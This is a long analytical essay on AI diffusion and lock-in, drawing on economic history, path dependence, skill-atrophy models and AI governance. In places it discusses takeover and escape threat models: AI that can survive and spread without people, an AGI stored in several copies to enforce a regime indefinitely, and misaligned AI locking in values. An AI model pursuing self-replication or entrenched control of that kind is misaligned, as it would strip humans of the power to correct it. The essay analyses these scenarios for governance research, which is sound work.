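McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This suggests that buying AI is easier than reorganising a business around it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion predicts. But the figure doesn't show whether profits rose by more at the companies that already benefited. A company might also save money with AI but have to pass all the savings on to customers because its competitors use AI too.

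None of these headline figures separates agents from chatbots. OpenAI publishes some data on Codex, its coding agent, and The Next Web reported that active users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026. Requests for tasks that would take eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold. OpenAI benefits from reporting fast growth, and growth from a small base can look dramatic. The figures still suggest that use of agents is growing much faster than use of AI in general.

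Use of autonomous AI is heaviest inside the laboratories that develop it. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers ran coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, although people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day. Few other employers would pay that, so the laboratories are a poor guide to how an accountant's office will use AI next year, though a better one to how fast the models will improve.

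### Jobs that nobody advertised

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

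That pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI were doing the work of junior staff. It produces no dramatic announcements, and layoff counts alone would miss it because graduates who can't find a first job haven't been laid off.

But the study can't establish that AI is the cause, and presents it only as a possible one. The 1.5 million depends on extending an old trend through a pandemic, a hiring boom and a steep rise in interest rates, any of which could have changed how many office workers companies wanted. The decline also began in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and agents could do very little, so agents can hardly explain how it started. Comparing occupations with similar exposure to interest rates but different exposure to AI would be more informative than the national total.

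### A cap on papers, and a new record

Universities and journals publish research slowly, so many scientists first post their papers on arXiv, a free server where moderators screen submissions without full peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it called the cap a stopgap response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

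Submissions then rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. That was a 4.4% increase in one month, slightly faster than the average before the cap, when doubling in two years required growth of about 2.9% a month.

One month is weak evidence, since submissions vary with conference deadlines and might have risen further without the limit. Such a cap could also work poorly because it restricts only people who submit three or more papers a month. If AI helps many more people write one paper each, the total can keep growing while everyone obeys the rule. Co-authors could also get around the cap by taking turns submitting.

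arXiv changed its rule quickly because it needed no vote in a parliament, but the change didn't give it more capacity to judge papers. A cap is quick to write because it ignores quality, so it may hurt a productive scientist with three good papers more than a careless one with two bad ones. Deciding which papers deserve attention takes expert time, and AI has made papers easier to produce without increasing the number of experts. CRUX warned app stores to prepare for the same problem after its agent published an app.

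Laws are slower still. None of the three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law by early December.

### Why 64-fold is the wrong measure of the gap

A common way to compare the speed of AI with the speed of government is to ask how much task length grows while officials write a rule. If it doubles every $d$ months, then over $m$ months it grows by a factor of

$$G = 2^{m/d}$$

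For a rule that takes 24 months, $G$ is $2^6$, or 64, if the doubling time is four months, and about 11 if it is seven months. A 12-hour horizon would grow to 768 hours in the first case, which is more than four months of full-time work for a person, and to about 129 hours, or roughly three weeks, in the second. Even if the doubling time stays constant, uncertainty about its length makes a sixfold difference to the horizon by the end of one rule-making process.

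Neither number measures how much society changes in those two years, partly because equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

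More importantly, many jobs don't consist of long tasks. In the benefits office, each caseworker originally decided 500 claims a year, spending three to four hours on each. A 12-hour horizon already exceeds that. Making it 64 times longer might change nothing in the office, because the agency is limited by the error rate, the right of appeal and the question of who answers for a mistake. The ratio can also understate the effect of progress, since a modest rise in ability can matter a great deal if it turns failed attacks into successful ones. On the security institute's hardest network, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while its GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

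How much delay weakens a rule also depends on its content. A list of tasks that agents may perform could be obsolete before it took effect, at either doubling time. A requirement that a named official be able to explain and reverse every refused claim would apply equally to an agent with a horizon of 12 hours or 768, because it doesn't mention ability. But it would work only if the agency still employed enough people who understood the claims.

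## Which changes become hard to reverse

Whether a rule comes too late depends on what it has to undo. A government can often ban a use of AI years after it began, if people can still go back to the old way and someone can afford the cost. Changes become locked in for several reasons, which differ a lot in how long they last and who could end them.

Sunk costs are usually the weakest reason a change becomes hard to reverse. A company may keep an inferior machine because it has already paid for it, and running it is cheaper than buying a better one. Puffert, in the survey *Path Dependence*, calls this the most trivial form of path dependence because it ends when the machine wears out. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that AI's physical infrastructure and supply chains will be costly to change once they exist. That is true, but companies will have to replace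 the chips in a data centre anyway.

Railways show how an arrangement can outlast all its original parts. More than half of the world's routes use track 4 feet 8½ inches wide, a gauge that George Stephenson copied from the coal tramways where he had worked. None of that early equipment is still in use, but the gauge has lasted because railways replace track and wheels at different times, so each new part has to fit the old ones. A gauge is also more useful to each railway when neighbouring railways use it too. Spain's gauge still differs from France's because converting it would cost an estimated $5 billion.

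AI agents could become similarly entangled. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* treats a technology as infrastructure once others organise their work around it and can't replace it without serious disruption. The benefits office in the earlier example could change its AI supplier fairly cheaply while the system only drafted letters. If courts, banks and claimants' own agents began exchanging data in that supplier's format, the office would need their cooperation to switch.

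### How a small lead grows

Many technologies also have increasing returns: they get better or cheaper as more people use them. An urn containing one red ball and one blue ball, a model named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows what this does to early luck. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance that the first three draws are all red is

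$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4}=\frac{1}{4}$$

and the chance of three blues is the same, so the first three draws match half the time. Three coin tosses match only a quarter of the time. After three reds the urn holds four red balls and one blue, and the next draw has an 80% chance of being red.

The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The first draw moves the expected final share from a half to either a third or two-thirds, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Undoing a lead also takes more balls later on. After three red draws, adding three blue balls makes the numbers equal, but after a thousand draws, with red at 80%, it takes about 600.

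*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models users who choose between two technologies. In a simple version, some users get a benefit of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, and the others have the opposite preference. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its benefit. At first people pick their favourite, so the lead varies at random. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so B gets no new users. If the two groups are equally common, chance determines which technology wins, after about 440 adopters on average.

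Neither technology is better overall in that version. In Arthur's other example, A starts out worth 10 and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. Everyone chooses A, although B would have been better for anyone arriving after the first 30 users if those users had chosen it. With 90 users, A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31.

A subsidy just large enough to make each user choose B would have to cover the first 20 users if it began at the outset, at a total cost of 63. B would then win unaided. If the subsidy began only after 90 people had adopted A, it would have to cover 50 users and would cost about 383, six times as much. Arthur concludes more generally that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily change such an outcome.

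According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that B's owner has a good reason to pay, since the owner could sell below cost early and raise the price later. This objection requires B to have an owner, while Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology. It also requires the owner to know that B will turn out better, and people usually don't know that about a new technology.

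The objection is only partly reassuring for AI agents. Companies own the leading products, so some company will probably back a better agent. But nobody owns the alternative of having caseworkers decide claims, so no investor will subsidise it in the hope of later profit.

### What the keyboard dispute settled

The best-known supposed example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that it won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing first on QWERTY machines. Offices bought those machines because they could hire people trained on them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had it. August Dvorak's rival layout, introduced in the 1930s, was never widely adopted, although experiments seemed to show that it was faster.

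*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. A 1944 US Navy study of fourteen typists, selected by the Navy, favoured the Dvorak layout, but a later, more careful government study by Earle Strong found no benefit. According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong's typists needed 100 hours of Dvorak training just to regain their old speed. Strong then compared them with equally able typists who practised on QWERTY, and the Dvorak group did no better.

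Other estimates give Dvorak a small advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put it at 2–6%, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did. So David was probably right that history helped determine which keyboard won, though the choice has done little harm, as his critics argued.

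The time needed to switch layouts supports the critics. A person who types for 500 hours a year and becomes 5% faster saves about 24 hours a year, so it takes just over four years to recover 100 hours of retraining. At 10% it takes a little over two years, and on Strong's results the typist never recovers the time. *The Dvorak Keyboard* notes that computers now let people change layout without changing equipment, so any typist can switch without waiting for an employer or a manufacturer. This makes QWERTY a poor precedent for irreversible harm from AI.

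British coal wagons are a better example. Well into the twentieth century, railways hauled coal in small, outdated wagons that mostly belonged to collieries and other private owners. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and brought society a return of about 24%. But regulations required the railways either to carry the old wagons or to compensate their owners heavily, and the savings would have been small until most of the old wagons were gone.

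The wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War. The country could have afforded the change decades earlier, but no railway could make it profitably. This is lock-in through organised interests, which are groups that benefit from an arrangement and have the means to defend it. A law that entitled AI companies to compensation whenever a government withdrew permission for an agent could have a similar effect.

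### Fifteen ways to lose an option

Governments may also lose the ability to restrain AI before they have chosen to do so. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists fifteen developments that could have this effect and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He is most concerned about models that could directly cause a catastrophe, help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

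| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of AI that can survive and spread without people |
| Difficult (6) | Chips that nobody can track; new chip production that nobody can track; training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research; social dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
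| Reversible (4) | Evasion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Developing a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse because its developer can't prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised AI chips), but a few are enough to run it. Governments would therefore have to monitor small computing sites as well as big data centres. Countries that had no part in building the model would have to share the cost.

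Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse. Smuggled chips leave few records, and armed forces may refuse to open their data centres. With enough political support, governments could look for hidden chips and move them to monitored sites, but they would need cooperation from the states holding the chips. Barnett also says that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible, which is more pessimistic than the rating. Prevention looks much easier, since governments could require new chips to report their location and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it.

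A state's refusal of international inspection is reversible because its leaders can change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Accepting inspection mainly requires giving up military secrecy, which only the governments that hold the secrets can do. Barnett also rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, but this may be optimistic, since the owners of coal wagons kept their privileges for decades.

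These ratings apply to each development separately, but Barnett also marks which ones can cause others. If states refuse inspections, limits on research may fail. Researchers would then keep finding more efficient training methods, until somebody could train a dangerous model outside the monitored data centres and release it. A reversible decision can therefore lead to an outcome that is almost impossible to reverse. Eight of the other fourteen developments can lead directly to a dangerous model. Two of the eight are in the reversible group, but governments can reverse them only until the model exists.

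Barnett assumes that governments would restrain AI mainly by limiting the computing power used for training, while still letting people use existing models. More efficient training methods undermine that plan in particular, and no government can make researchers forget them. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 GPUs today and nothing else changed, ten would be enough after a little over eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster one.

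Other kinds of restraint would last longer. A law that makes a hospital pay for its AI agent's mistakes works the same way however few chips it took to train the agent. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments that rely on liability and will tolerate more risk. But liability would do little to stop a group from training a weapon in secret, so the list is still alarming for the worst dangers.

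Many governments would have little say in this. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined 35 speeches and public statements from African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. These countries mostly use frontier AI that others build, yet the documents contain little about technological dependence. To stop relying on a foreign model, such a country would have to buy another one, probably also foreign, or pay enough trained people to do the work.

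### Skills that nobody practises

That last option gets more expensive as people forget how to do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this loss with two equations:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=D(1-D)\left[\gamma(K-H)+\delta\bar D\right]$$

$H$ is human skill, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. In the first equation, people learn at rate $\alpha$ from the tasks they still do, and forget at rate $\beta$ as they delegate. They learn faster if they already have some skill. The constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, lets them relearn even if their skill falls to 0.

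In the second equation, $K$ is the AI's capability. People delegate more when $K$ exceeds their own skill, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly they respond. They also copy one another, so the equation includes the average level of delegation, $\bar D$, and the strength of social pressure, $\delta$.

Park and colleagues simulated this with 100 people. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while $K$ was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at a $K$ of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They therefore place a critical threshold near a $K$ of 0.85. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where richer resources can destabilise predator and prey populations.

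The threshold of 0.85 comes from the simulation. In the equations alone, a society with full skill and no delegation is stable for any $K$ below 1, provided that nothing disturbs it too much. In the simulation, random events push individuals out of that state before $K$ reaches 1. The threshold is the point where the resulting curve is steepest, and it moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 as the other assumptions change.

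The evidence for forgetting is more direct. Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than others on exams without it. Experienced doctors who had used AI for twelve weeks to examine patients' colons found 21% fewer precancerous growths without it. Among airline pilots used to autopilot, 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness, which Park and colleagues treat as a 38% loss of average skill. They use these figures to calculate values of $\beta$, which imply that with complete delegation the doctors would lose half of their skill in about 35 weeks and the pilots in about 29 years.

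Each calculation fits one rate to one observed loss, so the fit couldn't have failed. Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but the technology in that test was the internet, and they accept that the test can't establish causation. They say current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which remains a hypothesis. By their measure, which is based on test scores, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so if the threshold is real, AI crossed it before anyone proposed it.

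Their claim of irreversibility also looks too strong. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and they estimate the recovery time at roughly $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$. This estimate assumes that learning stays at its slow initial pace. In their first equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, so once people stop using AI, skill rises from zero to a half in about $4.6/\alpha$. Recovery is still slow, because if the rate constants for learning and forgetting are equal, regaining half of a full skill takes between six and seven times as long as losing it.

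During that time they would have to do without an AI that did the work better, and according to the second equation, they would keep being drawn back to it. Having to accept years of worse work while people relearn is therefore a bigger obstacle than any inability to relearn. Patients or benefit claimants would suffer many of the consequences, and they probably wouldn't have chosen to delegate the work in the first place.

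Keeping a skill takes less work than rebuilding it, though more than Park and colleagues suggest. With $K$ at 0.90, a rule that people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises average skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as 92% more capability, but people would still have lost about 70% of the original skill. Doing two-fifths of tasks without AI raises average skill to 0.528. In the benefits office, deciding a fifth of the claims by hand would occupy 80 caseworkers, twice as many as the office kept after it handed over decisions. The agency would have to justify their salaries every year as protection against a failure that might never happen.

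### Could AI keep a regime in power indefinitely?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most extreme claim about lock-in. They argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could preserve a regime or a set of values for extremely long periods. They call a feature of society locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has fallen sharply, even if it still changes from year to year.

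William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarises other researchers' account of how a dominant power could use AGI to keep its rules in force. The power would write a constitution, align an AGI with it, and put that AGI in charge of enforcement, including the police and military machines. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy it. As later versions learned and changed, the original could check whether they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The stored AGI would remove one reason human regimes change, which is that rulers die and their successors want different things.

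The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier MacAskill book, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person while their values change greatly. People can copy software forever, yet it decays as conditions around it change. People could reload the original AGI to check whether a later version had drifted, but that wouldn't help with questions the constitution doesn't cover.

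*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will eventually fit badly, because advanced AI creates situations that the statement's writers did not foresee. Suppose a constitution from 2035 protects "citizens", and fifty years later the country contains a billion digital minds. The AGI has to decide whether they count as citizens. Either answer could transform the regime, even if every version of the AGI passes its loyalty test.

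The plan also depends on very reliable alignment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers an AI system that refuses to help build a successor unless the successor will keep the same guarantees. It notes that steering one system is already difficult and steering many generations would presumably be harder. A ruler who failed to steer them would not lock in his own values, although a misaligned AI might lock in others.

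Even a perfectly loyal AGI might face rivals. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, argues that digital people could make a society stable for billions of years, but accepts that competition between societies could keep causing change. MacAskill replies that one power might dominate the world, or that defence might become so much easier than attack that no state could conquer another. Hanson considers such a takeover unlikely, and warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent bad values from spreading could itself lock values in.

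MacAskill adds that a regime could gain permanent control in stages, using ten years in power to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of the regime falling changes from one period to the next. If the risk is 10% in every period, the regime has about a 48% chance of surviving the first seven, or 1,270 years, and will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Hanson's argument about decay implies that the risk won't keep shrinking. MacAskill thinks it could, because AI would prevent rebellions and the supply of disruptive inventions would run out, but there is no past regime on which to test this.

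Values could also narrow without a dictator. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. In the model, a population can converge on shared values that are worse for most or even all of its groups. This is a mathematical result about a simplified society, and nobody has shown that it is happening. If it did happen, it would be hard to reverse, because many people would have to change at once and the AI advising them would reflect the existing consensus.

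A dictatorship enforced by AGI would be easy for the ruler to reverse, provided the ruler had kept the power to order the AGI to stop, but anyone else would have to defeat an automated army. With an AI-enforced treaty, there might be no ruler on either side who could give that order. An expiry date would avoid much of this danger, and it is easy to add before the AI starts enforcing the treaty.

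## What earlier technological transitions show about early choices

Precautions such as expiry dates are worthwhile only if early decisions about a technology tend to last. Five cases often come up in arguments about AI: the Industrial Revolution, electrification, nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the early internet. The useful questions about each are what people chose early, what else they could realistically have chosen, how long the effect lasted, and whether anyone corrected it. The answers differ a lot, and in at least one case it isn't clear that anyone made the crucial choice.

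### Sixty years of British wages

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, while the average real wage, on Charles Feinstein's index, rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. These figures come from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), which names the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book. Allen estimates that the share of national income going to profits rose from about 20% to over 40%.

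Bad choices play little part in Allen's explanation of these numbers, though people who cite them as a warning about AI often assume otherwise. In his model, the new machines raised the demand for capital, which raised profits. The owners saved and invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow in line with productivity. If he is right, Parliament could have eased the hardship during the pause in wage growth, but it couldn't easily have prevented the pause in 1790.

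*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives more weight to power. Fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. The paper's main example is the handloom weavers, who at first benefited from machinery. In the early 1700s, it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795 it took 300 hours, and the cheap yarn created well-paid work for weavers, many of them former spinners. Then power looms spread, and weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

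An observer in 1800, with twenty years of good data, would have concluded that machines help workers, and many economists did. In 1819 David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told Parliament that machines had not reduced employers' need for workers. Two years later he retracted this in a new chapter of his main book. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) retells this history for the present debate. The history is a good reason not to read too much into the first years of working alongside AI agents, because a technology can raise the value of a job for a generation and then replace it.

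Economic historians still dispute the size of the pause. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects the output figure to 39% and notes that Allen's own wage series rose by 18%. He also reports much higher wage estimates by Clark and by Humphries and Weisdorf, but sees no good reason to prefer them.

| Estimate for Britain, 1780–1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
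| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Allen's series | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also thinks the usual comparison uses the wrong prices. Labour's share of national income is

$$\frac{w/p}{Y/L}$$

where $w$ is the money wage, $Y/L$ is output per worker and $p$ is the price of what the economy *produces*. Dividing wages by the price of what workers *buy* shows how well they lived, but not how the country divided its income. The two prices moved apart because British manufactures such as cotton cloth got much cheaper. With the right price, Crafts finds that labour's share hardly changed. Profits did rise, from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords. Bouscasse (2025) attributes the stagnant wages to rapid population growth. So workers' living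 standards probably did lag, but it's doubtful that machines, or the people who owned them, were the main reason.

The later reforms are easier to document. Parliament sent inspectors into textile mills in 1833 to enforce limits on child labour. It repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept bread expensive, in 1846, and limited the factory hours of women and teenagers in 1847. Many working men got the vote in 1867, and trade unions got secure legal standing in 1871. On Allen's figures, real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before the last two reforms, so the reforms probably did more to make working days shorter and safer than to start the growth in wages.

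They also came too late for the weavers. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been 69 in 1850, roughly when Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity started to reach most people.

### Electric motors on steam-age shafts

Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove American factory machinery, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors supplied less than 5% (*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). By 1929, some 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors supplied about 78%. Large productivity gains did not come until the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster.

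The delay was partly due to factory buildings. In a steam-age factory, an engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive. The big savings came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop for changes while the others kept going. But this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that still made money.

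Group drive was therefore an early choice that nobody needed to correct, because it disappeared along with the old plants. But politics affected the timing. David and Wright note that electricity got much cheaper after regional utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments. The end of mass immigration from Europe also pushed industrial wages up by 50–70% relative to prices in about a decade, and employers reorganised work as they rewired their factories. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was broader than a few lucky inventions.

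Paul David's *Computer and Dynamo* uses the dynamo to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. The parallel supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of adoption. It supports them less on reversibility, because some small decisions made during electrification were never reversed. In the 1890s, Tokyo's electricity company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. Japan still has two incompatible grids, so when the 2011 earthquake and tsunami knocked out power stations in the east, the west could send only about one gigawatt across the divide.

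Tokyo bought 50 Hz generators in 1895, and Osaka chose 60 Hz ones soon afterwards. Nobody buying them expected the choice to matter in 2011, when the split between the two frequencies limited how much power western Japan could send east after the earthquake. By contrast, Thomas Edison's highly public campaign for direct current failed within a few years. The amount of attention a choice gets at the time seems to be a poor guide to how long it will last.

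### Two attempts to control the bomb

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Countries that cheated would face punishments that no veto could block. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed before controls began. Neither country gave way, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

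The Baruch Plan may not have been achievable, even though only one country had nuclear weapons at the time and it had very few. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. He had little reason to accept inspections that would stop his scientists while the Americans kept their knowledge, and the US Senate would probably have rejected anything much more generous. If so, 1946 was already too late, or perhaps too early, for a political agreement, although the technology was still new.

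The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required much less. The five countries that had already tested weapons kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. By then the two superpowers shared an interest in preventing new nuclear-armed rivals. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s, but today there are nine. The treaty is part of the reason, but so are American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb programme, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

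So the failure of 1946 didn't prevent a useful agreement 22 years later, although the later agreement had to accept arsenals that the earlier one would have abolished. The wait was also dangerous. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war was 1% a year, which is an invented number. Over 22 years the chance of at least one war would be

$$1 - 0.99^{22} \approx 0.20$$

Late correction looks harmless in this case partly because the world got through those years without a war. Anyone who cites the treaty as proof that AI rules can wait should also account for the risk during the waiting period.

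### A weak treaty that got stronger

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main gases responsible, by the late 1990s, but this was too small a cut to save the ozone layer. The negotiators signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the hole over Antarctica.

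The Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because its members could change it. They had to review the limits against new evidence at least every four years, and a large enough majority could tighten the limits on the listed chemicals for everyone without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward. The protocol would score very well on the measures of a critical juncture, because the negotiation was short and its effect will last for generations.

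The negotiators in 1987 could have waited for proof. In hindsight, a short wait would have done little harm, since strong evidence arrived within about a year, but they couldn't count on this. A long delay would have been much worse, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century. Even with nearly complete compliance, scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

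But conditions were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits while it worked on substitutes. Even so, some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the members had to agree in 2016 to cut those as well.

### A short law that stayed the same

The American liability rule for the internet dates from the same period of cautious optimism about new technology, but its later history has been very different. In 1991 a court ruled that CompuServe, an online service that didn't screen its users' posts, wasn't responsible for them. In 1995 another court ruled that Prodigy, which did screen posts, could be sued as their publisher. Together, the rulings apparently made it safest for a company not to screen posts at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act,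 under which, roughly, an online service isn't the publisher of what its users post and may remove objectionable material in good faith. The next year a federal appeals court read the rule broadly enough to protect a service even after someone had complained about a false post.

In this case historians can study the alternative, because Congress chose it for copyright in 1998. A service that hosts pirated material keeps its protection from liability only if it takes the material down after a proper complaint. In 2000 the European Union adopted a similar condition for illegal content in general.

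Facebook started in 2004 and YouTube in 2005. Section 230, passed in 1996, allowed them to carry posts from huge numbers of users without checking each one, and to moderate without becoming liable for whatever they missed. It also meant that someone defamed by a post could usually sue only its author, who might be anonymous or unable to pay. The law did more to determine who pays for harm from users' posts than whether social media would exist. The popular idea that it created the industry is too strong, because the same companies grew quickly in Europe under the stricter condition, and the American constitution would block many lawsuits over harmful but lawful speech anyway.

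Thirty years later the core of the rule is intact. Congress made an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's own recommendations could fall outside the protection. Politicians in both parties want larger changes, but some want companies to remove more content and others want them to remove less. The legislators of 1996 were thinking about message boards, and they didn't set a date to review the rule.

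### A line on the map of Peru

Five examples can't show how often the past has lasting effects, and economists have tried to measure this statistically. *Persistence studies* (Cioni, Federico and Vasta, 2022) examines 75 articles published in ten leading economics journals since 2001 that look for the historical roots of present conditions.

One of the most careful studies is about forced labour. From 1573 to 1812, Spain's colonial government made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, under a system called the *mita*. Communities inside a set boundary had to send men, and those outside it were exempt. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) compared people who live just inside that boundary today with people who live just outside it.

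The idea is that most things that affect income, such as altitude and climate, change gradually across a landscape. If living standards jump exactly at an old administrative boundary, the boundary is probably responsible. In slightly simplified form, the equation is

$$c = \alpha + \gamma M + X'\beta + f(\text{location}) + \phi + \varepsilon$$

where $c$ is the logarithm of a household's consumption and $M$ is 1 in the former *mita* districts and 0 elsewhere. $X$ contains altitude, slope and family size, $f$ is a smooth function of location, and $\phi$ adjusts for which stretch of the boundary is nearest. The jump is $\gamma$, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else.

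Dell used only a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where the two sides were alike. Within 100 kilometres of it, altitude averaged 4,042 metres inside the *mita* area and 4,018 metres outside, and Spanish tax assessments from just before the *mita* were nearly the same. She left out the city of Cusco, the old Inca capital, because it would have been rich anyway.

Household consumption in 2001 was around 25% lower in the *mita* districts, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher. Dell's three main estimates of $\gamma$ for households within 100 kilometres run from −0.277 to −0.337, which means 24% to 29% less consumption. The most flexible version, which controls for latitude and longitude, gives an estimate of −0.284 with a standard error of 0.198, so that estimate alone is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The stunting estimate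 uses far more data, from nearly 159,000 schoolchildren.

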